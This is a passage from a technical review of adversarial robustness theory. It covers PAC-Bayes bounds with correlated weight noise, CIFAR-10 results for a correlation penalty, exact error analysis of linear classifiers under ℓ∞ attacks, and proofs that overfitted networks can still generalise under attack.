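More noise makes Q overlap more with P, which lowers the divergence, but too much noise changes the scores. The bound is therefore best for networks whose scores change little when a lot of noise is added to their weights. With n = 50,000 and η = 0.05, the term containing the divergence is below 0.5 only if the divergence is below about 770.

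Under attack, the bound uses robust margins instead of clean ones, and the scores must also tolerate the noise when the inputs are altered. In the ℓ2 bound for ReLU networks on which *S2O* builds, this replaces the largest input length b with b + ε. For CIFAR-10, b is at most 55.4, so an ε of 0.5 raises the term by less than 1% for the same weights and margin. Any large effect of the attack would have to come from the weights or the robust margins.

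Earlier proofs use independent noise in each weight. *S2O* allows correlated noise and derives a bound that gets tighter as the correlations shrink. This motivates a penalty on correlation during training, but the step from theorem to penalty involves several approximations:

1. The squared entries of the correlation matrix replace the determinants and norms in the bound.
2. A Gaussian approximation estimates this matrix from the curvature of the loss.
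3. The method keeps only the part of the curvature that depends on the layer's inputs.
4. The experiments apply the penalty only to the last layer.

The theorem does not show that a network with more correlated weights has a larger generalisation gap, because whoever proves a PAC-Bayes bound chooses the noise and can choose independent noise for any network.

The table shows the measured effect on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

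| Weight of the penalty | Clean, test | PGD-20, training | PGD-20, test | Gap | AutoAttack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.41% | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 83.22% | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.65% | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
| 0.3 | 82.89% | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |

At a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap falls by 3.2 points, 2.3 of which come from higher test accuracy. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises by only 1.2 points, about twice the standard deviation between training runs reported earlier for PGD training. At 0.3 the gap is smaller still, but most of the reduction comes from a worse fit to the training data, and accuracy under AutoAttack is lower than without the penalty. The penalty adds about 19% to the training time.

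### Exact errors for linear classifiers

A regulariser with a smaller bound than another does not necessarily have a smaller error. For linear classifiers, one can sometimes calculate the errors themselves. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) analyses two-class problems in which training minimises a convex worst-case loss plus λ times a penalty on the weights. Both n and d grow without limit while n/d stays fixed. The inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the label depends on w⋆·x, possibly with noise. The paper scales ε with d, as in the analysis of consistent attacks.

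In this limit the errors of the trained classifier ŵ no longer vary from sample to sample. They depend on the length of ŵ, its dual norm, and its inner product with w⋆. A small system of equations gives these three numbers for a chosen loss, penalty, ε and n/d, without training a classifier.

Without label noise, the clean error is the angle between ŵ and w⋆ divided by π. The adversarial error also includes the inputs that ŵ classifies correctly but whose score lies within ε‖ŵ‖_* of zero. Since the scores have a standard deviation of ‖ŵ‖₂, this part depends on ε‖ŵ‖_*/‖ŵ‖₂. For example, two classifiers in 100 dimensions can both have a cosine of 0.8 with w⋆ but differ in ‖ŵ‖_*/‖ŵ‖₂. Under an ℓ∞ attack, this ratio is 5 if the classifier has 25 weights of equal size and 75 zeros, and 10 if it has 100 weights of equal size.

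| ε | Adversarial error, 25 weights | Adversarial error, 100 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 0.01 | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| 0.05 | 31.6% | 44.4% |

The two perform equally well without an attack, but their adversarial errors differ by 13 points at ε = 0.05. A penalty that favours a small dual norm can therefore help more as ε grows. This agrees with the main finding of Vilucchio and colleagues, that the best norm for the penalty depends on ε and that the choice matters more for larger attacks when data are scarce. Penalising the dual norm, which is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack, can substantially improve both robustness and clean accuracy.

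The choice of training algorithm can have a similar effect. Gradient descent without a penalty behaves much like training with an ℓ2 penalty that weakens as the run gets longer, and related algorithms correspond to penalties in other norms. Vilucchio and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption by citing evidence that many other input distributions give the same errors for linear models in high dimensions, but no comparable evidence is available for deep networks.

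### Overfitted networks that generalise

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that a deep network can have almost no adversarial training error and still do well on fresh data, so such a low training error does not always lead to robust overfitting. For two classes, they construct infinitely many ReLU networks whose adversarial training loss is arbitrarily small and whose population adversarial error is of the same order as the lowest possible. The result requires the classes to lie at least 2ε apart, the data to be of good quality and ε to be small. If the function to be learned is smooth enough, the network needs only slightly more parameters than there are training examples.

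The separation condition is plausible for CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues cite a measured ℓ∞ distance of at least 0.42 between images from different classes, while 2ε is about 0.06 at ε = 8/255.

Overfitting can be harmless in principle. We can bring a robust classifier's training error to zero by changing its predictions only within the perturbation sets of the mislabelled training examples, provided that these do not overlap the sets of examples with other labels. The change affects a new input only if that input's own perturbation set overlaps one of the changed regions. If inputs were spread evenly over the unit cube with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the probability of overlapping any particular region would be below 10^(−2700). Real images are far more concentrated, so we can infer little about CIFAR-10 from this probability, but Shi and colleagues likewise assume a distribution that is not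 too far from uniform.

They also conclude that a robust generalisation gap is inevitable. They mean that these networks have a higher adversarial error than clean error, not that the population adversarial risk exceeds the empirical adversarial risk.

The construction proves that some parameters that fit the training data generalise well, but others that fit it generalise badly. For example, the earlier lookup table also has no adversarial training error if it is extended to return the stored label throughout each training example's perturbation set. Whether training finds good or bad parameters depends on the procedure and the data. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear classifiers on certain mixtures of two classes, adversarial training can fit noisy data and still generalise under attack. They also cite a proof that, for inputs made up of patches, the trained network generalises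 on clean data but shows robust overfitting.
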